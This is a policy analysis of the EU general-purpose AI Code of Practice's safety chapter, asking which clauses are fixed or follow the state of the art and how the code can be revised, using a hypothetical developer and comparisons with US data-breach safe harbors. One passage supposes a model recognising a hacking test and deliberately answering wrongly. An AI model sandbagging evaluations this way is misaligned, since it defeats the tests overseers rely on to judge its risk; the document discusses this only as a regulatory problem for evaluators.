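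The main reply is that a shared minimum is better than none. Wildeford describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each can gain by being less careful. Voluntary commitments can start to change this once enough companies keep them that courts treat them as best practice.

The numbers for Tarnbrook give this reply some support. Moving a developer from 4% to 2% prevents €40 million of expected harm for €15 million, a net gain of €25 million a year. Keeping a developer at 2% when it would have gone to 1% causes a net loss of €10 million. If some developers pay for the harm one time in five and the rest always pay, immunity has a net benefit when the first group makes up more than two-sevenths of developers.

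But that compares immunity with having no minimum. If the law made the code compulsory and left liability in place, society would gain the €25 million from each weak developer without losing the €10 million from each strong one. Full immunity would also interrupt the process Wildeford describes, because courts could no longer judge a company that had followed the old code against a better practice.

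## Which parts of the EU code are fixed, and which follow the state of the art?

How strongly these pressures affect signatories of the EU code depends on whether its clauses name particular methods or ask for the best current ones. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text, which has ten recitals, ten commitments divided into numbered Measures, a glossary and four appendices. The clauses on testing mostly follow the state of the art, while the fixed clauses mostly concern security, company organisation and deadlines.

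| Clause | What a signatory has to do | Fixed or moving? |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals (f) and (i) | Read the chapter in light of its purpose, and count better methods as progress | Moving, but only a guide to interpretation |
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | Keep the framework at least state of the art, and reassess it every 12 months or sooner | Moving, on a fixed timetable |
| Measure 2.1, Appendix 1.4 | Assess four named risks and look for others | Fixed minimum, open search |
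| Measures 3.2 to 3.4, Appendix 3 | Use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | Moving |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Moving (the listed methods are examples) |
| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Moves as models improve |
| Measure 5.1 | Use safety mitigations that keep risk acceptable | Fixed result, open method |
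| Measure 6.1 | Protect the model against certain kinds of attacker | Fixed minimum |
| Measure 6.2, Appendix 4 | Adopt the listed security measures or equivalents | Fixed list, substitutes allowed |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the Model Report when its reasoning no longer holds, and every six months for the most capable models | Moving, with a fixed timetable for some models |
| Measure 8.1 | Decide who is responsible for risk | Fixed arrangement that counts as enough |
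| Measure 9.3 | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Fixed |
| Measure 10.1 | Keep records, including reasons for the choice of methods | Moves with the methods |
| Appendix 2 | Compare a model with a "safe reference model" to qualify for lighter duties | Partly tied to July 2025 |

### Testing has to keep up

The AI Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Being standardised and being state of the art can conflict, because the newest tests rarely have a standard protocol. Measure 3.2 of the code leaves out the word "standardised" and requires evaluations that are "at least" state of the art. It prescribes no particular test, but gives examples such as question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It also requires some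 open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

Appendix 3 adds conditions that any fixed test would eventually fail to meet. Evaluators have to get at least as much out of the model as the likely criminals could, so if criminals learn to connect a model to better hacking tools, the evaluators need comparable tools. They also have to test the model as customers will use it, and the results need external validity, meaning they are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

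Measures 3.3 and 3.4 apply the same standard to risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm, and to estimates of how likely and how severe that harm is. The standard is less demanding here than it sounds, because a signatory may express its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", and because a duty to work at the forefront of a field requires little when the field has few good methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that measuring risk and deciding how much to tolerate may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

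The wording is weaker for mitigations, since Measure 5.1 requires only "appropriate" ones. According to the glossary, an appropriate measure can come from best practice, the state of the art or something newer still, provided it is suitable and necessary for its purpose. Tarnbrook could therefore keep using an output filter from 2025. But Appendix 3.3 requires Tarnbrook to test the filter with at least state-of-the-art techniques, including deliberate attempts to get around it, and Measure 4.2 prevents it from releasing the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. So Tarnbrook can keep the old filter only as long as it withstands new attacks. Recital (a) sets a stricter standard, under which appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

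Recital (f) offers some reassurance to a developer that fears losing legal protection if it changes its methods. Under the recital, alternatives deserve recognition as advances if a signatory can show that they are more efficient and at least as safe. Given this and the open wording of Measure 3.2, it is hard to see how the AI Office could treat a switch from Tarnbrook's hacking questions to the network trial as a breach.

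Recital (i) adds that signatories should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, because AI develops quickly. This can also count against a signatory, since Tarnbrook could hardly defend a useless test by pointing out that no clause named a better one.

### Most of the fixed parts are minimums

Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
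- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The list is a minimum, because Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to search for other systemic risks, drawing on broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. In doing so, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office or the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, so officials can draw attention to a new risk without changing the code. A company can conclude that a risk it finds this way isn't systemic, but it can't drop any of the four on the list. It must also define tiers of model capability for those four, while for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. An auditor with little time will probably start with the four.

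#### Attackers with a million euros

Measure 6.1 requires signatories to decide which attackers their security has to stop. These must include insiders and a type of outside group defined in the glossary. The group is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals and spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

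This description could age quickly, because AI lets a small team do more. Suppose that in 2027 ten professionals with AI agents can do what fifty could do in 2025. If "comparable to ten" refers to ten professionals with the tools of the day, Tarnbrook's security has to improve as those tools do. If it refers to what ten people could do when the drafters wrote the definition, the minimum stays the same. The glossary doesn't specify which reading applies. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to include "other expected threat actors" and to consider what their models can do now and are likely to do later, which should raise the goal. The goal could then cover attackers backed by governments, but the signatory initially decides whether to expect them.

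One exemption lightens the security duties over time. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As the best downloadable models improve, more of the older closed models will qualify. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free. A developer's most advanced model qualifies only if a better one is available to download.

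#### A list of security measures

Appendix 4, the most specific part of the chapter, requires multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who can access the weights, and several dozen other measures. This specificity makes it seem especially prone to lock-in.

But the drafters paired each measure with an objective. For example, the encryption is meant to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or in transit. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in its Model Report. The rule for common specifications is similar.

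Following the whole list isn't necessarily enough, because a company's security also has to stop the attackers chosen under Measure 6.1. An outdated item is therefore more likely to waste money than to leave the model weights exposed, as long as the company takes the overall goal seriously. Companies may still keep a few pointless measures to avoid writing a justification for dropping them.

#### A presumption about the organisation chart

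Measure 8.1 contains the chapter's only presumption that a signatory has met a Measure. It applies to a company that, as appropriate for its risks, does all of the following:

- gives a board committee or an independent body the job of overseeing systemic risk;
- makes executives who run research or products responsible for managing it;
- has another executive, with no role in those activities, support and monitor the work;
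- assigns somebody, such as a head of internal audit, to check whether it all works.

Smaller companies get simpler versions of these. This presumption applies only within the code and is not a presumption of conformity.

Fixing this part of practice probably does little harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that banks, nuclear operators and airlines have long used risk committees and internal audits. A good organisational structure still works when models improve. A company could satisfy the presumption with a committee that never asks about the hacking tests, but it would still have to meet Measures 8.2 and 8.3, on resources and risk culture, which have no such presumption.

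The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these Measures, focuses on Measure 8.1 because it found the greatest need for clarification there. It draws on other safety-critical industries to turn the Measure into a detailed checklist. Companies will find this useful, and auditors will have more items to check in the part of the chapter that was already closest to a checklist.

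### Models from before July 2025

Appendix 2 sets lighter duties for a new model that is about as safe as an older one, called a "safe reference model". The older model qualifies if it went through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report was sent to the AI Office. It also qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025.

The second way uses the models that companies were selling in July 2025 as a baseline, without requiring companies to assess them by the code's own methods. The signatory must also know enough about the older model, which the code assumes if the signatory developed it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable. In a statement on the same Future of Life Institute page, the drafting chairs and vice-chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro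 as examples of advanced models at the time.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

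If a model passes for every risk, its developer doesn't have to get an outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators access afterwards, report every six months or publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. If the older model later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

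For frontier models, the July 2025 date should matter less every month, because a model much more capable than o3 should also score much higher. Saturated benchmarks are the greater danger. Suppose Tarnbrook's reference model and its new model both score 97% on the hacking questions, but in the network trial the reference model succeeds in 10% of attacks and the new one in 60%. If the benchmarks for general ability were saturated too, the two models would look equally safe from their scores alone.

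The drafters partly guarded against this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and Tarnbrook must allow a margin for measurement error. If the company knew the results of the network trial, it would also fail the third test. The gap is largest for a company that never ran the trial. The appendix also does not limit chains in which each model is slightly stronger than its reference model and then, after a full assessment, becomes the reference for the next.

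### What "best practice" and "state of the art" mean

Many of the code's clauses depend on how its glossary defines "best practice" and "state of the art". Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best ways to assess and mitigate that risk "at any given point in time". State of the art means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice".

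Best practice can therefore become less demanding as well as more. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so the accepted view is that of a very small group. If several of them stopped running uplift studies because they take too long, an uplift study might no longer count as best practice after a year or two, even though nobody had found anything better. The definition makes this somewhat harder, because providers have to accept a method as the *best* way to assess risk, and they could drop a study to save money while still thinking it a good method. But their real reasons may be hard to prove.

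It is also unclear how many providers have to accept a method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company that adopted its peers' leading practice on every point would score 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, 22 percentage points above current practice. For risk governance, the gap was 55 points. If best practice means what most providers do, it is far below what the leaders do. These scores are for published commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

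A fall in best practice would first affect clauses that ask for "appropriate" measures, such as those on mitigations and monitoring after release. Evaluations have more protection, because the forefront of research still includes a published test even if no developer runs it. This is an advantage over the American bills that refer to "industry best practices".

Taken literally, though, the definition of state of the art could set a standard that no existing method meets. If every provider adopted the best hacking test available, that test would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to go beyond it. A sensible regulator would probably accept the test anyway, reading the definition to mean that companies can't rely on common practice when researchers have something better.

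"State of the art" has a different meaning in European standardisation. The Commission said in a draft of its request for AI standards that the state of the art does not necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises that definition as vague to the point of being circular, since it leaves unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. If a future standard for general-purpose models used the same definition, its "state of the art" might be closer to what the code calls best practice. Companies could then move from the code to a standard that uses the same phrase but requires less of them.

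### Who decides what is state of the art?

The code doesn't name anyone to decide what counts as the state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code explains how to identify a state-of-the-art measure, settle competing claims or decide when new evidence should change what regulators expect.

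In practice, the signatory decides first, because it has to choose its tests before it can release a model. The AI Office can disagree when it reads the Model Report, and a court may make the final decision if the dispute leads to a fine. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may also publish guidance on the code's concepts. Under recital (i), signatories should read the chapter in accordance with such guidance, so the AI Office could announce, without a formal revision of the code, that the hacking questions are no longer good enough.

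To do that, it would have to follow the research closely. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a unit for this purpose. The AI Office has since asked outside experts for help. For example, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited them to a workshop on embedded evaluations. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records another workshop the Office held, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators.

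Eder and colleagues, whose memo came from The Future Society, a policy organisation, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose that the wider community of experts should establish what is state of the art. Any company, university or independent researcher could put forward a method, and the AI Office would decide whether it qualified, with help from the Scientific Panel where needed. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises three criteria:

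- *Availability:* providers can actually use the method. If full publication would be dangerous or make the method less effective, partial disclosure may be enough.
- *Proportionality:* the method strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Uncertain or high risks can justify a more expensive one.
- *Verifiability:* independent experts can check the claims made for it, for instance by reproducing the results.

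The AI Office would list the qualifying methods in a register, with the sensitive details open only to some readers.

Under these criteria, the network trial would become state of the art only once other developers could build the copied network at a reasonable cost and somebody independent had confirmed that the trial worked. Companies therefore wouldn't have to adopt every new method as soon as a paper described it. But reproducing a difficult test can take months, and a stronger model may be out by then.

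A register would give Tarnbrook clear guidance on what to do, which the glossary doesn't. It could also become what the drafters avoided, a list of approved methods that companies follow until somebody updates it. That would depend on how quickly the AI Office added new methods and whether it removed old ones. The experts would also have to agree on which methods work, and Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management is still limited.

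#### The reasons a signatory has to record

Signatories make the first decision, so their records matter. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep a detailed description of the model, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions. If it relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method to show that it follows the code, it must keep track of its reasons for choosing that method too. It gives these records to the AI Office only on request, and can wait until then to assemble the reasons.

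This makes it harder for Tarnbrook to keep using the hacking questions out of habit. If the AI Office asks, Tarnbrook has to explain why the questions count as state of the art, and having always used them is a weak justification. But the Measure doesn't expressly require a company to list the methods it considered and rejected. The AI Office would learn why Tarnbrook chose the questions, but might have to ask separately why it rejected the network trial. Rejecting the trial would arguably be a "key decision", but the code doesn't define that term.

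Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects more broadly that even where the code requires a justification, the provider has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate one. Martino Lena's example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model. The model sometimes refused requests during tests of its dangerous abilities, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice because it makes the model look more dangerous. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report much lower scores from the same test. Better science can't fully settle whether to risk overstating or understating a model's abilities, so a requirement to use the latest methods leaves such choices open.

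### When a good test stops working

Suppose Tarnbrook has signed the code and releases a model called Alder on 1 September 2025. Its main hacking evaluation is the set of questions, which experts considered sound that July, and Alder scores 55%. In January 2026 researchers publish the network trial, and in April a second group reproduces the results. By then, the best models from other companies score about 95% on the questions. Tarnbrook plans to release a stronger model, Birch, in October 2026. When must Tarnbrook replace the questions?

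#### The model already on sale

For Alder, the answer comes from Measure 7.6, which requires Tarnbrook to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Measure's examples of such grounds include developments that materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods or undermine the external validity of past tests.

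The questions can still show that Alder, at 55%, is weaker than models that score 95%, so its score remains meaningful. The network trial is a bigger problem for Tarnbrook. If other models that score around 55% can break into the copied network, the old result no longer supports Tarnbrook's case. The Measure also lists a material improvement in methods as one of the grounds for an update, so waiting to update would be risky, at least once the second group had confirmed the results in April. Tarnbrook might still argue that a better test matters only if it casts doubt on its case.

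Under Measure 1.2, updating the document requires a new full assessment, which must use evaluations that are state of the art at that time. Tarnbrook can reuse whatever is still appropriate, perhaps its biological tests, but it cannot use the hacking questions as its main evidence.

Tarnbrook should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Appendix 3.4 suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so a delay of several months would need a good explanation. But if Tarnbrook deliberately makes a change that requires an update, such as giving Alder new tools that make it much more capable, it has to complete the assessment before it releases the change.

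If Alder is among Tarnbrook's most capable models, an updated report is also due every six months, so by early March 2026. But Tarnbrook can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exception makes sense unless testing methods have changed. In that case, the six-monthly check may not happen, and any reassessment depends on whether Tarnbrook acts on the new research.

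Measure 3.5 requires Tarnbrook to give independent evaluators free access to Alder after release, including a version with the fewest safety mitigations. If one of them ran the network trial and published the result, Tarnbrook could hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem. Tarnbrook may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

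#### The yearly review and the next model

Tarnbrook must reassess its framework by 1 September 2026, 12 months after Alder's release. It must check whether its methods suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, then update the framework if it is no longer state of the art. The framework describes methods only at a high level, so it might not name the questions. If the framework refers only to "rigorous testing of hacking ability", Tarnbrook could review it, leave that wording unchanged and miss the outdated test.

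Tarnbrook's firmest deadline is for Birch, which it must fully assess with state-of-the-art evaluations before the October release. If Birch scores 96% on the questions, Tarnbrook can no longer use them to measure how much more dangerous Birch is than Alder.

The questions may also stop working as a measure of acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If Tarnbrook's highest tier began at 90% on the questions, Birch has now passed it. Tarnbrook then needs a higher tier and a different way to tell whether Birch has reached it, because the questions can't show that. This requirement makes a saturated test hard to ignore, even if nobody at the AI Office notices.

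Tarnbrook can still use the questions during development, when Measure 1.2 allows lighter automated tests that don't meet the standards of Appendix 3, with a fuller assessment if the results call for one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes this as an application of proportionality, the principle that effort should match risk. But a model as strong as Birch would score high on the questions every time, and each high score would call for a fuller assessment, so Tarnbrook might as well start with the trial.

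#### A model that recognises the test

Suppose Birch scores only 40% on the questions, but its written reasoning shows that it recognised them as a test and gave wrong answers on purpose. This is deception under the glossary's definition, and Appendix 3.2 requires Tarnbrook to minimise the risk of it with state-of-the-art techniques. Tarnbrook can learn very little about Birch's ability from the 40% score. If the finding gives Tarnbrook reason to think Alder did the same, Tarnbrook must also reopen Alder's assessment, which saturation alone might not have required.

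The network trial may not solve this problem, because Birch might recognise the copied network too. The best available test, which the code can require, may still be a poor one. Measure 4.1 covers some of this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin that allows for tests failing to bring out a model's full abilities. Tarnbrook could also learn from how people use the model after release, though that would come too late to support the decision to release Birch. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce of signatories discussed such information in July 2026, and describes it as a possible complement to tests before release. If Tarnbrook can't show that the risk is acceptable with the margin included, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict the model, add mitigations and assess it again, or keep it off the market.

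## How can the EU code itself be revised?

The clauses that ask for state-of-the-art methods can become more demanding without a rewrite, while changing the list of four named risks, the description of attackers with €1 million or the reporting deadlines requires a revision. The AI Office can organise one, but the new text applies only to signatories that agree to it.

### A review at least every two years

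Article 56(8) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes where appropriate, particularly as standards emerge. It sets no deadline and does not let the AI Office rewrite a code by itself.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may facilitate updates when the technology, the risks or its experience with the rules changes. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office has committed only to reviewing the code, so it could decide that the code still works and leave it unchanged.

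According to Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025), 13 appointed experts led the drafting of the first code over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants and four rounds of drafts and comments. For a new text, the AI Office may propose a "streamlined" process. The Commission would then have to assess whether the new text covered the Act's duties, which took about three weeks in 2025, and invite companies to sign.

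### Guidance between reviews

Guidance is quicker because nobody has to sign it: recital (i) already commits signatories to reading the safety chapter in accordance with it.

Guidance from the AI Office could settle some of the chapter's ambiguities. For example, it could explain that the ten professionals in the description of attackers have the AI tools available at the time. But guidance can only interpret the existing text. It could not plausibly add a fifth risk to the four named, or cut a 15-day reporting deadline to five days. A court could also reject the AI Office's interpretation.

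An earlier draft of the code gave guidance a stronger role. The glossary in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let the AI Office confirm which methods were state of the art, and excluded any evaluation methods "listed by the AI Office as insufficient". The AI Office could have settled the dispute over Tarnbrook's hacking questions by listing them as insufficient. The final glossary has no such rule. The AI Office can still publish its opinion of the questions, but Tarnbrook would have more room to dispute it.

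The Commission has used interpretation sparingly. Guidelines on key concepts accompany the code. The Commission's report on Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk, followed on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. The report uses ordinary legal interpretation, based on the wording, the surrounding text and the purpose. It covers only one of the chapter's ten commitments, and company organisation is the part that goes out of date most slowly. It is unclear whether a research report counts as the "guidance" that signatories agreed to follow.

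### Rules that need no signature

Under Article 56(9), the Commission can impose common rules on every provider only if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The code met the deadline, so only a finding of inadequacy would now allow the Commission to impose such rules.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU regulation amending the AI Act, did not remove this power. It replaces only paragraph 6 of Article 56, so paragraph 9 stands. Paragraph 9 still refers to an assessment by the AI Office, while the new paragraph 6 gives that task to the Commission. This mismatch should not matter much, because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

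A provider might argue that the August 2025 deadline applied to both conditions, and that the power lapsed once the Commission had found the code adequate. That reading is possible but strained, because the Act requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes, and these evaluations would have little point if it could not respond to a bad result.

The Omnibus removed a milder tool, the power to give a code "general validity". Lawmakers explain in the amending text, published by the Council of the EU, that a formal act of approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". The Act never made clear how general validity would have affected companies that had not signed, but the Commission might have used it to move everyone to a revised text. Now the Commission has to either persuade the signatories to accept a revision or declare the code inadequate, which would take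 away the document they all rely on.

A harmonised standard would not need signatures either, but there is no sign of one yet. Until then, recital (d) recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover parts of the chapter. If an international body published a good standard for trials on copied networks, Tarnbrook could perhaps use it without a change to the code.

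### The problem of consent

Suppose the AI Office completes a revision in 2027. The new chapter adds a fifth risk and requires every signatory to protect its model weights against government-backed attackers. Tarnbrook signed the 2025 version and doesn't want to pay for the extra security.

Tarnbrook does not have to accept the change. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will share an updated text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. The preamble to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also stated that updates would be "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign" them. Tarnbrook can sign the new version, keep following the version it already signed, or withdraw from the code.

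#### Does the old version still help?

The Commission has not explained what happens to a company that does nothing when the code is revised. Under the Omnibus, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and its August 2025 assessment covered the July 2025 text. While that assessment stands, Tarnbrook can argue that it still follows an adequate code.

The Commission could probably end that argument by announcing that the 2025 text no longer covers the duties in Article 55. The Act has no special procedure for withdrawing an adequacy finding, but it requires the Commission to monitor whether codes achieve their objectives and to publish its assessment of their adequacy. Article 56(9) also implies that this assessment can be negative. Article 56 does not guarantee a transition period like those for replaced standards, though companies that had relied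 on the earlier finding would have a fair claim to some notice.

Even without a withdrawal, the old text would help Tarnbrook less. Following the code never proved compliance conclusively, and officials could treat the new version as evidence of what the Act now requires. They would probably ask Tarnbrook to explain each difference from it, much as they ask non-signatories for a gap analysis.

Staying on the 2025 version also would not let Tarnbrook keep its outdated hacking questions, because that version already requires state-of-the-art evaluations. Tarnbrook would avoid the new fixed content, namely the fifth risk and the higher security minimum. So the need for consent most slows change in clauses that can be updated only by revising the code.

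#### Who has the stronger position?

A single company that refuses the new text is in a weak position. If Tarnbrook withdraws, it has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. If it stays on the old text while its competitors sign the new one, its security will look worse than theirs.

If several leading developers refused the revision, the Commission would find it harder to respond. It could supervise two versions of the code side by side, soften the new one, or find the old one inadequate and start work on common rules. The last option would mean a dispute with most of the industry, and the Commission would have to write detailed safety rules without the signatories' cooperation. Drafters who foresee this may leave out the most expensive improvements from the start. But developers who refused would also be taking a risk, because common rules could be stricter than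 the revision.

The signatories can already discuss such things in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most of them have joined it and that it meets at least once a year. The taskforce can comment on draft guidance, discuss new research and hear from outsiders. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

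Through the taskforce, the AI Office can learn early that a clause is out of date, and signatories may accept a change more readily if they have discussed it for a year. The taskforce also gives the companies that must consent to a revision regular access to the officials who would organise it. Outside researchers have no equivalent seat, although the AI Office has published the taskforce's rules and member list and promised to register its meetings.

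### What the drafters asked for

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter wanted more than a promise of reviews. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism on the day it published the code. They had made similar recommendations four months earlier, in an appendix to the third draft. The final chapter has no such appendix, so these remain requests to the Commission.

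| | Third draft, March 2025 | Chairs' statement, July 2025 | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every two years, with changes where necessary | On a regular cadence, such as every two years, and not necessarily as thorough as the first drafting | At least every two years |
| Guidance | Keeps the code in line with current best practice between reviews | Continuing advice on how to comply as things change | The AI Office "may" issue it |
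| Emergency updates | To prevent an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, or to limit the damage | Only in "very rare and exceptional cases", possibly with immediate effect | Its questions and answers on the code provide for none |

The Commission accepted the interval but promised less about the faster tools. Its page on the code still has the July 2025 text and does not mention a revision in progress.

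Emergency updates are the hardest of the three to reconcile with a voluntary code. In the third draft, the chairs did not settle who would issue them or how, and asked for suggestions. An update can take effect immediately only if companies have agreed beforehand to be bound by it, and the 2025 text contains no such agreement. Without one, the companies with the most reason to resist an emergency measure could refuse to sign it.

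In an emergency the Commission could instead use its enforcement powers against a particular model. That may be enough if one model is dangerous, but it would be less effective if researchers discovered that a safeguard every developer uses had stopped working, because the Commission would have to deal with each company separately.

The chairs wanted a foresight unit to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. Staffing affects revision because officials with urgent deadlines will tend to put off guidance that nobody is demanding.

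The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft largely drew on what companies already did. It saw the code as a useful compliance tool that would not raise standards much for now, and hoped regular updates would strengthen it. If the Institute is right, a code that is never revised would hold companies to roughly their own practice of early 2025.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from a company that hosts open AI models, supported regular updates because they would let developers focus on more immediate risks. Without updates, drafters would have to guess what the technology would look like years later.

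### Two years compared with the pace of AI

In July 2025, when o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the leading models, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of it, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

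The benchmark went from almost impossible to almost solved in 14 months, and the first review of the code was still up to ten months away. Mathematics is not one of the code's four risks, and progress on it does not measure a model's ability to hack into a hospital's systems. But a hacking benchmark could become useless just as quickly, and the two-year schedule would not require anyone to review the code in the meantime.

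If the AI Office starts its review in July 2027 and drafting again takes eleven months, the new text will appear in June 2028, almost three years after the first. If every later cycle also took 35 months and new ideas emerged at random times, the average wait before an idea could enter the code would be about 17 months, and the longest would be almost three years. If the AI Office finished each revision within 24 months, the average would fall to 12 months. These estimates don't include the time companies need to put the changes into practice.

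The delay is tolerable for testing as long as signatories and the AI Office take the phrase "state of the art" seriously. It matters more for the security minimum, because a signatory in 2028 could still interpret it as describing the attackers of 2025.

Soder and Prović warn that the code could become obsolete without a formal way to update its technical provisions on a regular, predictable schedule. Prović works at the AI Office, but the brief gives only the authors' own views. A predictable schedule need not be fast, and there are good reasons not to reopen the code every few months.

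### The case for revising slowly

The chairs chose a regular interval to make the rules more predictable for providers. A company that knows the text will stay the same until 2027 can hire staff, build software and plan its releases around it. If the requirements changed every six months, a developer might still be installing one set of protections when the next version of the text required different ones, and would have reason to wait before spending anything.

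Each new version also gives signatories an occasion to leave. A company that would not otherwise withdraw may reconsider when presented with a revised text. Frequent updates could therefore produce a more current code with fewer signatories.

A revision can also weaken a text. Between the third draft and the final version, the drafters replaced a duty to use "state-of-the-art" safety mitigations with a duty to use "appropriate" ones, and dropped the AI Office's list of insufficient methods. Both changes may have had good reasons, but they show that even the strongest clauses can be weakened when a text is reopened. Someone who cares about safety might prefer to keep the 2025 wording on evaluations rather than risk a weaker version in 2027.

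Slow revision is easiest to defend for clauses on matters that rarely change, such as who oversees risk or how long a company keeps its records. It is much harder to defend for the description of attackers, because delay leaves models easier to steal, even though it saves developers money. The AI Office could leave the general text alone and issue frequent guidance on whatever changes fastest.

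## What happened when other industries were protected for following a code?

The EU code is only 17 months old, so it can't yet show what happens to practice over the years as a code gets older. Five arrangements outside AI offer older evidence: US state laws on data breaches, password rules, US headlamp rules, privacy programmes for children's websites, and the UK's security code for telecoms companies. They bear on lock-in in different ways and aren't a representative sample, so counting how many froze would prove little. Two aren't full safe harbors, since the headlamp rules are compulsory and the UK code gives only modest protection, but they still help to separate the effect of a legal reward from the effect of the text.

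### Data breach laws with an update deadline

In 2012 a data breach at the insurer Nationwide exposed millions of records. Regulators and state attorneys general spent five years on the case. The question of what "reasonable" security meant kept coming up in settlement talks, and nobody could answer it. In *Carrot Beats Stick*, Curtiss (2026) traces Ohio's safe harbor to that frustration. The state's attorney general asked a group of experts which practices companies should follow and how to get companies to adopt them, and the experts recommended rewarding companies that did.

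Ohio's 2018 law gives companies an affirmative defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. A company qualifies if it follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* refers to the "current version" of each framework. A company has one year from the publication of a final revision to conform to it.

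Other states copied the design but changed the reward for compliance or the deadline. Curtiss compares most of these versions, and the Texas statutes (2025) contain a more recent one.

| State | Reward | Time to adopt a revised framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) and Oklahoma, for hospitals (2023) | Affirmative defence to tort claims | One year |
| Utah (2021) | Affirmative defence, which also covers a poor response to the breach or a failure to notify people | A reasonable time, given the urgency and cost |
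| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Six months |
| Iowa (2023) | Affirmative defence to tort claims | The framework's own timetable, up to one year |
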